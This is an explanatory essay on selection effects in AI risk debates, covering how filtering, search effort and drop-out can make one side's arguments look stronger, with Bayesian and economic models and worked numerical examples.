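# How outsiders can tell whether one-sided AI risk arguments reflect merit or selection

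## Two explanations for a one-sided body of arguments

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The usual argument is that developers may build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Researchers call this unsolved problem alignment.

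Much of the writing on AI risk comes from a few overlapping communities: LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI; effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good; and AI safety organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their written arguments for and against the claim that advanced AI is dangerous appear publicly in forum posts and comments, papers, reports, books and debates. Far more of these arguments support the claim than oppose it. This may be because the danger is real and the better arguments support the claim, or because of who does the writing and what their readers reward.

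Both explanations came up in a LessWrong comment thread on *Hashing out long-standing disagreements seems low-value to me* (2023), a post in which Nate Soares of MIRI explained why he had stopped trying to settle old disputes with other researchers. One commenter worried about selection effects and illustrated the worry with made-up numbers. In the example, there are 50 units of evidence for doom and 500 against, and LessWrong users have found 25 of the units for and 5 of the units against. A reader of the forum would see five times as much evidence for doom as against it, even though the full evidence is ten to one against. When someone asked why the commenter thought anything like this was happening, the commenter replied that LessWrong had far more arguments for "alignment will be hard" than for alignment being easy.

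Another participant replied that this surplus has two possible explanations. The forum might be selecting good arguments, which might point towards difficulty, or it might be selecting arguments for reasons unrelated to quality. The reply added that arguments for a round Earth are also easier to find than arguments for a flat one, and "that doesn't demonstrate a non-epistemic bias".

The first commenter conceded that the surplus of arguments alone could not decide the matter, but objected to the comparison on the grounds that a round Earth has massive empirical evidence behind it and the case for AI catastrophe has nothing close. The logical point still holds, but the objection shows why the comparison feels so decisive. People already know the Earth's shape without counting arguments, so they can see that the arguments are one-sided for a good reason, whereas the answer on AI risk is still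 in dispute.

### Pass rates and search effort

A simple formula can express the distinction, though neither commenter wrote one. The pool is all the arguments on a question that people have produced or could readily have produced, including unpublished ones. People search the pool and find some of these arguments. Each argument they find then goes through a filter, since its author may not write it up and readers may not pass it on. The pass rate is the share of arguments, of a given side and quality, that get through the filter and reach readers. Quality is how far an argument should change the view of a competent reader who checked every step.

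Now compare arguments of equal quality q from the two sides:

R(q) = (pass rate of danger arguments of quality q) ÷ (pass rate of reassuring arguments of quality q)

If R is 1 at every level of quality, the filter selects for quality alone, and the selection is epistemic. If R is 3, a danger argument is three times as likely to reach readers as an equally good reassuring one, and the selection is non-epistemic. If R is below 1, the selection is also non-epistemic, but it favours reassuring arguments. The first commenter suspected something like this among researchers who work on making AI more powerful, since they have strong incentives to believe that their work poses no existential risk.

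The condition of equal quality matters because an unbiased forum can still pass on a larger share of one side's arguments. Suppose a forum passes on 80% of strong arguments and 10% of weak ones, whatever their conclusion. Its members find 100 danger arguments, 50 of them strong, and 100 reassuring arguments, 10 of them strong. Readers will see 45 danger arguments (40 strong, 5 weak) and 17 reassuring ones (8 strong, 9 weak). Someone who compared only the overall pass rates, 45% against 17%, would wrongly conclude that the forum is biased. As in the round Earth case, the imbalance comes from the quality of the arguments, and R is exactly 1 at both levels of quality.

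A fair filter can still leave an unfair record, because it acts only on arguments that somebody has found. What people find depends on search effort, which is how much work has gone into looking for arguments on each side. For arguments of the same quality, the number that reach readers is the number in the pool, times the share found, times the pass rate. Different combinations of these factors can therefore produce the same record. Each row below uses invented figures for arguments of equal quality, lists danger arguments before reassuring ones, and ends in a six-to-one record.

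| Source of the skew | In the pool | Share found | Pass rate | Reach readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More danger arguments exist | 120 / 20 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 30 / 5 |
| One-sided search | 100 / 100 | 60% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 30 / 5 |
| One-sided filter | 100 / 100 | 50% / 50% | 60% / 10% | 30 / 5 |

The skew reflects the subject itself only in the top row. In the middle row, every editor and voter has acted fairly and R is 1, but readers still get a lopsided picture. The commenter's example is worse than any of these. In it, 25 of the 50 units of evidence for doom reached the forum, but only 5 of the 500 units against it did. That is a fiftyfold difference in rates, large enough to reverse the true balance. The example does not specify whether the search or the filter caused the difference, and a reader who saw only the 25 and the 5 could not tell.

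Search effort is also hard to measure by counting hours or people. Many people have spent ten minutes thinking of reasons AI will not kill everyone, while far fewer have worked full time for years on the opposite case. Ten thousand short searches will mostly find the same few obvious objections, but a long one can find arguments that take several steps to develop. When both sides have searched thoroughly, as they have on the shape of the Earth, little remains to find and the imbalance in effort stops mattering much. The AI question is young by comparison. One participant in the thread called alignment "pre-paradigmatic", a common description meaning that it lacks agreed standards for good work, and guessed that the field would eventually discard more than 80% of its intellectual output.

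### Where selection can act

Even if everyone is honest, selection can enter at four points: what people look for, who joins the discussion, who stays, and what the community rewards.

The arguments people find depend on what they look for. Soares advised researchers to pursue whatever line of work they think fruitful without trying to resolve their disagreements with others in the field. This is a reasonable way to divide labour, but it also means that a person who expects alignment to be hard will spend their working time on the ways it could fail, and will find more of those than of anything else.

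The arguments themselves partly determine who joins the field. Soares thought it nearly hopeless to persuade an entrenched opponent, but he valued writing as a way to rally readers to one's research. The readers who rally are the ones the argument convinced, and some of them go on to write the next arguments. Other people never join. A commenter suggested that many machine learning engineers ignore the debate because, from a distance, they see a field that has long-standing disagreements about basic matters, makes few predictions that differ from ordinary expectations, and will carry on however well anyone criticises one part of it. An engineer who stays out for those reasons may have a good rebuttal that never enters the debate. The commenter also counted the three features as evidence that something was wrong with the field's thinking. Another participant replied that every science has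 old disputes that outlast debate.

Some people who join the community will find an early argument unconvincing and leave, so later arguments circulate mainly among the people it convinced. This can make the community one-sided even when each member reasons well.

Rewards include votes, attention, jobs and money. LessWrong readers vote posts up or down, and the forum holds a yearly review that picks about fifty posts to display prominently. These procedures are filters, but R depends on whether voters treat a good reassuring post as well as an equally good alarming one. One participant in the thread was confident that people at MIRI, at least, would do so, and wrote that a sufficiently good critique of the claim that powerful AI "won't just have human-friendly values by default" would cause the institute to throw a party and close. Another doubted that it would close, since other routes to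 disaster would remain. The first participant was predicting how people would treat an argument that those people think nobody has yet made, so the prediction is weak evidence about how they treat the criticisms they actually receive.

Science has a closely related problem called publication bias, in which studies with certain results are published more often than equally sound studies with other results.

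### Insiders and outsiders

R compares arguments of equal quality, so measuring it requires grading the arguments first. That takes expertise, which outsiders by definition lack. The people who have it mostly acquired it by joining the discussion and staying, so they have already passed through the suspected selection.

General knowledge of AI does not remove the difficulty. *"AI alignment" and uncalibrated discourse on AI*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, criticised the alignment debate from the perspective of someone who had encountered the community for years. It opened with a disclaimer that its author had read little on definitions of alignment and had tended not to read the large literature of forum posts. It also defined artificial general intelligence as any AI system powerful enough to replace humans at a task, which includes far less capable systems than the ones that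 worry MIRI. Readers in this position know the technology but have not seen most of the arguments they would have to judge. When they do read those arguments, they may find familiar terms used with different meanings.

The outsider also cannot simply wait for the experts to agree. Soares estimated, very roughly, that he had spent 100 hours trying to converge with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, and about 105 more with four people at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He had tried raw argument, facilitated discussion, slow written exchanges and live written debate, and none of them noticeably sped up agreement. Soares regarded Christiano as one of the field's most impressive researchers but assumed Christiano was making a mistake somewhere, and he added that Christiano should probably view him as weirdly entrenched. An outsider without either man's knowledge has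 no way to tell which of them is wrong.

One commenter in the thread rejected the whole approach, saying that talk of selection effects is too far removed from the object level. LessWrong's *Object level and meta level* explains the term with an example from climate change. "You should care because of the greenhouse effect" is an object-level argument, about the issue itself, while "you should care because most scientists agree" is a meta-level argument, about arguments. The commenter held that a person who has read what the other side wrote and found it uncompelling needs to look no further, because the fact that the other side disagrees is then "screened off". The number of people on each side is useful only as a clue to how good the arguments are, so someone who already knows how good they are learns nothing more from it.

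The reply is sound if the insider's own reasoning is correct, a condition the commenter stated openly. The thread did not discuss a further limit. An insider who has read an argument no longer needs other people's opinions to judge it, but reading it gives no information about arguments that were never written because nobody looked for them or because the person who would have written them had left. An insider could therefore judge every post on LessWrong correctly and still be misled in the way described in the middle row of the table.

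The reply doesn't help outsiders, because it recommends something they cannot do. The commenter saw this and offered them two options: build a detailed model of their own, or decide that the matter is not worth the effort. Building the model takes months of reading, mostly of material that has already been filtered, and turns the outsider into an insider. The commenter also accepted that bystanders who cannot tell who is right should lower their confidence, but denied that insiders should lower theirs to match. The commenter said that insiders hold narrower ranges of probability because they have gone further down a path, but granted that "any path has the same property", including the wrong one. An insider's confidence therefore gives outsiders poor evidence that the insider chose the right path.

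The commenter didn't say how far the bystander should lower that confidence. The answer depends on how one-sided the search was and how far R is from 1, and an outsider can find some evidence about both. They can investigate whom the funders paid to search, how readers received the good criticisms, and who left. These are facts about people and institutions, so investigating them doesn't require the ability to evaluate arguments about alignment.

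## How to update on arguments someone else has selected

An outsider who has learned something about the search and the filter must still decide how much to change their mind after hearing a one-sided case. They can use Bayes' rule, a rule from probability theory for revising beliefs. The odds that a claim is true after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

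The rule needs care with filtered evidence, meaning evidence that reaches someone because a person or process selected it for the side it supports. What the reader has observed is that someone showed them these arguments and no others, so the selection process belongs in the calculation:

odds after = odds before × P(these arguments shown | high risk, process) ÷ P(these arguments shown | low risk, process)

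Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and a leading proponent of the case that AI is dangerous, illustrated the point with a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. A speaker flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

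### Eight arguments for danger

The same calculation works for arguments about AI, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose each consideration points towards danger with probability 0.7 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low. A consideration pointing towards danger has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75, and one pointing the other way has a ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. If a reader starts at even odds and sees eight arguments for danger, their conclusion depends on how those eight were selected.

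| How the eight arguments reached the reader | Calculation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reported all ten considerations, eight for danger and two against | 1.75⁸ × 0.5² | 22 to 1 for high risk |
| The eight are the published part of twenty, and the other twelve point to safety | 1.75⁸ × 0.5¹² | 47 to 1 against high risk |
| Authors publish only arguments for danger, and the pool is equally likely to be ten or twenty | see below | 1.2 to 1 for high risk |

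For the last row, the reader needs the probability that a pool would contain exactly eight arguments for danger. If the risk is high, that probability is 23.3% for a pool of ten and 0.4% for a pool of twenty. If the risk is low, it is 1.1% for a pool of ten and 18.0% for a pool of twenty. Since the two pool sizes are equally likely, the ratio is (23.3 + 0.4) ÷ (1.1 + 18.0), or about 1.2.

The eight arguments make two of the four combinations improbable, but this reader has learned very little from them about the risk itself. The remaining combinations are high risk with a small pool and low risk with a large one, and only information about the pool can separate them. A reader who thinks a pool of twenty is three times as likely as a pool of ten should end at 2.2 to 1 against high risk, and one who thinks the reverse should end at 3.3 to 1 in favour.

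Multiplying the ratios together is valid only if the considerations are independent, meaning that once the level of risk is fixed, knowing which way one points doesn't help predict the others. Arguments about AI often fail this condition because they share premises. Suppose all eight danger arguments depend on the claim that capable systems will seek power whatever their goals are. They then succeed or fail together, so they count roughly as one consideration, with a ratio of 1.75 instead of the 88 for eight independent arguments. Combined with two independent arguments for safety, they leave the reader at 2.3 to 1 against high risk, whereas the table gave 22 to 1 in favour.

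Unpublished arguments can overlap as well. If the eight arguments in the table's second row reduce to two independent considerations and the twelve unpublished ones reduce to three, the odds of 47 to 1 against high risk shrink to 2.6 to 1. An outsider who cannot tell which arguments share a premise should distrust large odds in either direction.

### What a hired advocate's case is worth

Yudkowsky's essay continues an earlier one, *The Bottom Line*, in which the owner of one of two boxes hires a clever arguer to say that the owner's box contains a diamond. The arguer writes down the conclusion before looking at any evidence, so it shows only which owner paid more. A curious inquirer examines the boxes before writing a conclusion, which therefore depends on the evidence.

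A selected case is still some evidence. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) points out that a convincing case is usually harder to build for a false claim than for a true one. The eight-argument model can quantify this. Suppose an advocate publishes every argument for danger from a pool that everyone knows contains ten. If six are published, the odds are 1.8 to 1 for high risk. If only five are, the odds are 1.9 to 1 against, even though all five point towards danger, because a dangerous world would have supplied seven on average.

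In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky argued that a listener's estimate should rise steadily while the arguer talks and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then learns that no more arguments are coming. Another commenter added that a run of bad arguments is informative even before the end, because people tend to put their best material first. The debate about AI risk is still going, so an outsider can't assume that either side has presented all its arguments. But they can look at which arguments each side offers newcomers first, and count weak ones against that side.

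Yudkowsky also warned against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. Someone who knows a dispute well and has heard the best points on their own side has no reason to assume there are more they haven't heard when an opponent speaks. The warning to be suspicious applies to people who hear an argument for the first time and from only one side, as outsiders to AI risk usually do.

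### Why the filter is hard to model

These calculations assume that the reader knows the selection rule. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, examined what happens when the reader is wrong about it. In the coin example, a listener who knows the rule is never misled. But if the reporter mentions only heads and the listener thinks the three flips were chosen in advance, the listener will put the chance that the coin is biased towards heads at 89% when it should be 6%. With enough flips, selective reporting can support almost any conclusion. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still produce about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips, and a reporter can truthfully list all hundred.

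Consulting more reporters helps if only a few of them are selective, because their reports will differ from everyone else's, but it doesn't help if honest people all face the same pressure. Davis modelled this with a town whose residents punish anyone who reports more than one "blue" fact for every three "green" ones. The relevant facts are three blue, three green and three neutral. Each truthful resident can mention only one blue fact without being punished, but different residents pick different ones, so all three are discussed publicly, a third as often as normal. On a measure of how evenly the facts get discussed, the town scores 3.03 out of a possible 3.17, while strict partisans who suppress every blue fact score 2.58.

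Davis cautioned that the model's assumptions were made up, and the small loss it shows depends on them. Even so, in such a town, a visitor who counted mentions would badly underestimate the blue side, while one who collected distinct facts would find all nine. This suggests that, for AI risk, it is more useful to gather the different reassuring arguments that members of the worried community have made, even once and in passing, than to count how often they come up.

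Better information about reporters cannot remove another limit, which Abram Demski described in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), an essay collected on LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* page. In his example, a listener completely trusts a speaker who states theorems of arithmetic one after another. The hypothesis that the speaker will eventually state every theorem, and nothing else, keeps predicting correctly, so the listener comes to believe it. Since the listener also believes whatever the speaker says, they must believe every theorem, including those the speaker has not yet reached. But no computer program can reliably separate the theorems of arithmetic from the statements that arithmetic refutes, so no listener with finite computing power can hold all these beliefs consistently.

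The trouble in this example comes more from foresight than from dishonest selection. To know exactly why someone chose to say one thing, a listener may have to know everything else that person would ever say. In practice, listeners must rely on a rough model of the speaker.

Many people do not consider how the arguments were selected. In *What You See Is All There Is*, the economist Benjamin Enke investigated how people process selected information and proposed that selection may never come to mind. People who do not ask what is missing will take the eight arguments at face value, even if their arithmetic is good.

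### When silence gives bad news away

Economists have studied the same problem as a game between a person who holds evidence and a person who must make a decision. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who has several facts about a product. He can reveal or conceal each one but cannot lie, and he wants the buyer to buy as much as possible. Milgrom proved that if buyers can detect concealment and reason correctly about the salesman's motives, he discloses everything that matters to the purchase. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) contains essentially the same argument, which Milgrom credited to Grossman.

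Economists call the mechanism unravelling. Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 5, all equally common, and buyers at first assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 then gain by proving their quality. That leaves only qualities 1 to 3 among the silent sellers, so buyers lower their estimate to 2, and sellers with a 3 disclose too. The estimate falls to 1.5, sellers with a 2 disclose, and buyers can then conclude that any seller who stays silent has a 1.

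If the AI debate worked like this, an outsider could learn from what people left unsaid. A safety organisation that never discussed a well-known reassuring result would reveal that it had no good reply, and an AI company that did not publish the result of a safety test would reveal that the result was bad.

The proof assumes that the buyer can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", a strong assumption that Milgrom stated openly. He suggested that future work could drop it by making the number of facts random and unverifiable. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails in later models that did this, where the amount of evidence is uncertain and its holder cannot prove that there is no more. For instance, a fund manager with some bad years can present a short trading record, and investors cannot tell whether the fund is young or the manager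 has hidden the rest. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion for cases where the listener does not know how much the speaker knows.

A record that includes some contrary evidence can mislead in the same way. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender who can drop any observations from a dataset, while the receiver cannot see how many were dropped. A smaller dataset is less impressive, but dropping data lets someone with a large unfavourable dataset imitate someone with a small favourable one. In the eight-argument example, an author with eight arguments for danger and twelve against could drop ten of the twelve. The published record would then show eight for and two against, the same as the honest record that justified odds of 22 to 1 for high risk, even though the full twenty arguments justify odds of 47 to 1 against.

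People can also leave results unreported without trying to persuade anyone. Bénabou and Vellodi (2024), in *(Pro-) Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure*, modelled people who try a risky option and then decide, for the benefit of others, whether to report how it went. When initial uncertainty was high, people in the model reported only extreme results. A researcher who looked for a route to AI catastrophe and found nothing striking either way may likewise see no public benefit in writing it up.

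### Samples chosen for their strength

Selected arguments can still be informative. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer correctly assumes that everything left out is no more favourable than the weakest fact shown. Similarly, if someone offers their five best arguments and the weakest is poor, an outsider can infer that they probably have no other strong ones.

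*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines when the best results from a large batch are more informative than the same number of results taken at random. The University of Copenhagen's summary gives the example of an examiner who can either set questions at random or let the candidate choose from a longer list. If the random error follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, selection helps an evaluator who expects it. Suppose a researcher takes ten measurements, each with a standard error of 1, and reports only the highest. On average, it will be about 1.54 too high. An evaluator who knows there were ten can subtract 1.54, and the corrected figure has a standard error of 0.59, compared with 1 for a single random measurement.

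For other kinds of error, selection can do harm. Whether it does depends on the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a given result divided by the probability of that result or a lower one. Selection helps if, when the true value is higher, this rate rises proportionally more (or falls proportionally less) between a lower result and a higher one, and it hurts in the opposite case.

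To benefit, the evaluator must also correct for the right batch size. If the researcher had taken a hundred measurements, the highest would be about 2.5 too high on average, and the evaluator who subtracted 1.54 would overestimate by nearly 1. An outsider reading the best arguments for AI danger doesn't know how many weaker ones the authors discarded or how errors in arguments are distributed, and so has little reason to rely on the favourable result.

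### Competition between advocates

Courts deal with selection by letting both sides present evidence. As Yudkowsky describes the theory, two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and any piece of evidence will suit one of them. Milgrom and Roberts tested this idea mathematically in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They found that a well-informed decision-maker who understands the parties' motives may not need competition between them. Competition is generally not enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can make up for a lack of knowledge if the parties' interests are opposed enough. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who study competition in persuasion, restate the key condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

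These models suggest that an outsider can rely on the AI risk debate to bring out the truth to the extent that the stock of evidence is known, claims can be checked, and each side faces an opponent with equal means.

Outsiders usually don't know how much evidence an author has, because arguments come from open-ended searching and no author can prove that they have reported every one they found. Experiments are a partial exception. If an outsider knows that a company ran a standard set of ten safety tests but published only seven results, the outsider can treat the missing three as bad news, as Milgrom described.

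Some claims are easier to check than others. Other researchers can repeat an experiment on an existing model, and readers can verify a mathematical proof, but nobody can yet observe how a system far more capable than people would behave. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), by an alignment researcher who earlier studied cognitive bias for a US intelligence research programme, argues that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, and names alignment theory as such a field. That concern applies equally to confident predictions that advanced AI will be safe. Competition between the two sides works better on claims that can be checked, so an outsider can give those claims more weight, whichever side makes them.

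The condition of equal means also fails, though neither side is consistently favored. People who believe AI may kill everyone have a reason to spend years arguing about it, while people who believe the risk is negligible usually spend their time on other things. AI companies have ample money and an interest in reassuring the public, so they would want the truth known if the risk is low. But they can also reassure the public by ignoring the subject, or protect their interests by lobbying against a particular regulation, and neither produces careful replies to the arguments for danger. A third difficulty is that courts usually choose between two verdicts, while the AI question has many possible answers. There may be no advocate for evidence that the danger is real but comes from somewhere neither camp expects.

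### Counting arguments against the people who make them

If readers discount people for arguing a lot for a claim, those people may have no way to be believed. Suppose a researcher has concluded, after honest work, that the risk is very high. If the researcher publishes many arguments for danger and few for safety, a suspicious reader assumes the researcher is hiding good reasons for hope. If the researcher publishes as many arguments for safety as for danger, the same reader decides that nobody with so many reasons for hope can really think the risk is that high.

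Under probability theory, a reader's present estimate of the risk must equal the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing what the researcher publishes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if a long list of danger arguments would lower the reader's estimate, a more balanced list would have to raise it.

Readers can estimate what the arguers would have published if they had found the risk to be low, rather than count their arguments. Imagine an institute that studies whatever its staff think most important. It might have an 80% chance of publishing a large body of danger arguments if the risk is high, and a 20% chance if the risk is low, because its staff would then probably have moved to another subject. Its large output is therefore 4 to 1 evidence for high risk. For a campaign group that would publish just as much either way, the ratio is 1 to 1, so only the quality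 of its arguments can change the reader's estimate.

A member of MIRI's staff has defended the institute by saying that it set out to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, in a social circle enthusiastic about technology, and that Yudkowsky decided within a few years that the technology was dangerous. By the same account, an early major donor later withdrew because the institute had become too gloomy. If the account is accurate, it is good evidence that money did not buy the original conclusion. It is much weaker evidence about people who joined after MIRI had become famous for its pessimism. A literature can also be one-sided without anyone being dishonest or bought. Medieval scholars sincerely wrote many proofs of God's existence, and people who doubted that God existed rarely became scholars.

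The same staff member had published a long list of reasons to worry less about AI. Such a list should reduce a reader's suspicion that its author filters out reassuring arguments. In the eight-argument model, three in ten considerations are reassuring even in a high-risk world. An author who reported everything would therefore have only about a 6% chance of finding eight considerations that all pointed to danger, while an author who suppresses reassuring arguments would always produce such a record. That is why a complete absence of contrary reasons should make a reader suspect a filter.

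How much weight readers should give an author's list of opposing arguments depends on how easily an advocate could have written the same list. Conceding two weak points does little harm to an advocate's case and makes the rest look more trustworthy, as with the author who dropped ten reassuring arguments and kept two. A list deserves more weight if it includes the objections that informed critics consider strongest, if the author says how far each one lowers their estimate of the risk, and if the author repeats them to the public or potential donors. These tests also apply to a sceptic's published reasons for worry and to a company's account of its own risks.

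Even a fully candid list includes only the arguments its author has come across, so it omits the objections of people who left without writing them down.

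## How drop-out alone can produce a convinced community

When unconvinced people leave a debate, almost everyone left who knows the arguments may accept them, whether or not the arguments are good. The economist Philip Trammell described how this happens in a blog post, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, which Noosphere89 (2025) quoted at length in a LessWrong post with the same title.

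In Trammell's model, a person meets an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money or that Sikhism is true, and hears a first round of arguments for it. How compelling the arguments seem is their true strength plus a random error that averages zero. The person drops out if the arguments seem too weak. Otherwise, they tell an advocate what still bothers them and hear a second round of arguments in reply, and the process repeats. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, but only people who found the earlier arguments strong enough ever heard the deeper ones. Trammell added that if randomly chosen people had to hear all the arguments, most would remain unpersuaded.

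Suppose, for illustration, that the random errors in listeners' judgments follow a normal distribution, and that people keep listening only if the arguments seem to reach a certain bar. Arguments whose true strength is one standard deviation below the bar will still convince 16% of listeners in each round. Those who carry on have overestimated the arguments by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Arguments one standard deviation above the bar convince 84%, who have overestimated them by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. Convinced people therefore overestimate arguments on average, even when the arguments' true strength is above the bar.

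If each person makes a fresh error in every round, only one listener in 10,000 remains after five rounds of weak arguments, compared with 42% for strong ones. But if ten million people hear the first round of a weak case, about a thousand will accept all five. An outsider who meets those thousand will find them well informed and unanimous, and will probably never learn how many people heard the first round.

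### Five plausible steps

Trammell was more disturbed by cases built on a long, loose chain of inference. Suppose the case for AI danger has five steps: developers will build systems more capable than people, those systems will pursue goals, the goals will conflict with human interests, the systems will be able to defeat attempts to stop them, and the result will be catastrophic. Suppose also that 80% of people accept each step, regardless of which other steps they accept.

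Only 33% of people will then accept all five, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. Out of 1,000 people, 200 leave at the first step, 160 at the second, 128 at the third, 102 at the fourth and 82 at the fifth. Two-thirds of the original group reject the conclusion, yet 80% of people would disagree with any particular sceptic's reason for rejecting it. Believers can truthfully say that four-fifths of those who reached the last step were convinced, and that every sceptic they have met rejected a step most people accept. Trammell called this an "extremely secure-feeling position", but the numbers would be the same if the conclusion were false.

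The 33% figure assumes that people judge each step independently. If the same 200 people reject every step, 80% of the group will accept the whole argument. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, a researcher would have to ask people about all five steps, even after they reject one. One commenter under *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* complained that they could find no clear statement of the argument for a moratorium on AI research, and drafted one with six premises so that critics could say which they rejected. A survey could present such a list to people who would normally stop reading at the first premise.

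Some sceptics do seem to have stopped partway. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* describes interviews with 22 people in effective altruism who doubted the risk from advanced AI. The interviewer had found that some sceptics in the movement reasoned well, while others had stopped thinking about the subject and relied on arguments without having come across the convincing refutations of them. However, people who find a refutation convincing are usually those who kept reading. In the five-step example, 80% of people would side with the interviewer against each sceptic, yet most would still reject the conclusion.

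### Who is left after five rounds

People also differ in how easily a given kind of argument persuades them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people accept each round of arguments with probability 0.9, and the other 900 accept each round with probability 0.3.

| Round | People who hear it | Share of them from the receptive 100 | People who accept | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 360 | 36% |
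| 2 | 360 | 25% | 162 | 45% |
| 3 | 162 | 50% | 97 | 60% |
| 4 | 97 | 75% | 73 | 75% |
| 5 | 73 | 90% | 61 | 84% |

The acceptance rate more than doubles only because the audience has changed. The arguments in round five are no more persuasive than those in round one. At the end, 61 of the original 1,000 people (about 6%) are convinced, and 59 of them come from the receptive 100. If all 1,000 people had heard the fifth round, 36% would have accepted it.

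The 100 people in the example may be receptive because they are gullible, or because only they can follow a difficult argument that is correct. Noosphere89 argued that this ambiguity makes small groups with extreme views hard to judge. In some fields, a few people are responsible for much of the progress, so a small group may be right even though nearly everyone else fails to understand it. To an outsider, that group looks the same as one that selection has fooled. An interview that Noosphere89 quoted suggests that machine learning depends less on rare ability than pure mathematics or theoretical physics do, because experiments and engineering have contributed so much to it. If so, continued doubt among many capable machine learning researchers is stronger evidence against the arguments than similar doubt would be in pure mathematics.

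A commenter on the post objected that the model makes believers too easy to talk out of their belief. If believers are only the people who happened to accept every step, one more good objection should persuade many of them to leave. In the table's example, 12% of the remaining believers would leave in a sixth round, and in the five-step example, 20% would leave at a sixth step. The commenter thought that people with unusual beliefs resist new arguments far more than this, and suspected systematic biases, since people who believe one conspiracy theory often believe others. The table can represent such a bias, because a listener's 0.9 may reflect a general tendency to accept a certain kind of claim. But if people become harder to persuade after they join, drop-out is not the only cause.

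Another commenter pointed out that people in effective altruism often study the arguments for many rival causes but can pick only one as the most important, so they must have heard out several cases and rejected them. People who did this with AI risk are especially useful to an outsider because they know the later arguments without having been convinced by the earlier ones.

In the model, people leave at the first argument they find too weak. In a comment, Charlie Steiner suggested that real people might engage with all the arguments at different rates and gradually get fed up with the whole subject, though Steiner thought this made little difference to the result. It would matter to anyone interviewing the people who left, because they may have had no single objection. Someone who drifted away over two years may give the first reason that comes to mind, and a believer may refute it without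 addressing what actually put that person off.

In an exchange in the comments, a user called 1a3orn argued that a movement with a worse early argument will face fewer objections later. The comparison was with advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible opening story drives away everyone except the people most likely to pay. An abrasive leader can have a similar effect, because critics stop reading and the leader's followers notice that nobody has refuted the arguments. In the table's example, if the first round were so off-putting that only 5% of the less receptive people accepted it, instead of 30%, the acceptance rate in round two would rise from 45% to 70%.

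1a3orn thought belief systems would tend to develop this structure whatever their members intended, because the ones that drive doubters away early survive better. A true claim can drive people away too. Many people dismiss the idea of machines killing everyone because it sounds like science fiction, so those who keep reading will be unusually receptive whether or not the idea is correct.

### The objections that nobody develops

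Nuño Sempere, of the forecasting team Samotsvety, applied this reasoning to AI risk and recommended Trammell's post. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments for danger, while no community had put the same effort into arguments against it. Sempere still gave about a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, and aimed the essay at people who put the chance at 70% or 80% and up.

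It quotes a discussion among members of Samotsvety, one of whom compared the worried community to Christian apologists, Marxists and libertarians. Members of all these groups sincerely feel they are winning the argument, because they have answered every common objection and their opponents don't know the answers. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so a fair-minded person who reads both sides will often find the defenders better prepared. One forecaster needed some time to understand Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence precisely, and more time to see why they failed.

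The forecaster made the comparison to weaken one defence of the worried community, that anyone who looks at the merits will see that they favour its side. The forecaster did not think it showed that the community was wrong, since defenders of evolution had built a similar stock of replies to creationists and were right. The forecaster suggested checking instead whether people move towards one side as they become better informed, and whether that side's supporters seem to reason better in general. Drop-out can distort the first check. In the table's example, the best-informed people are also the most convinced, although the arguments did not cause this pattern.

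According to the discussion, the sceptics' best case may not exist yet. Neuroscientists, machine learning engineers and policy specialists may each decide that the argument fails in their own area and go back to work. If pressed for reasons, they would probably give weak ones, and the worried community would have good replies. Their case might be much more competitive if they had to spend years on the question. The forecaster noted that even Ben Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, at the sceptical end of the existing debate, think AI is a very big deal.

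Sempere added that advocates of the case for danger rarely have to face all the objections at once. Advocates had told him that newcomers each have their own reason for rejecting the case, and that they can be persuaded one at a time. Each newcomer then brings one objection to someone who has prepared for dozens. An outsider can weigh the objections together by collecting them from many critics and asking how likely it is that every one of them fails. Sempere expected a similar imbalance in responses to his essay, because he had spent a few days on it and the community could easily spend several weeks arguing against it.

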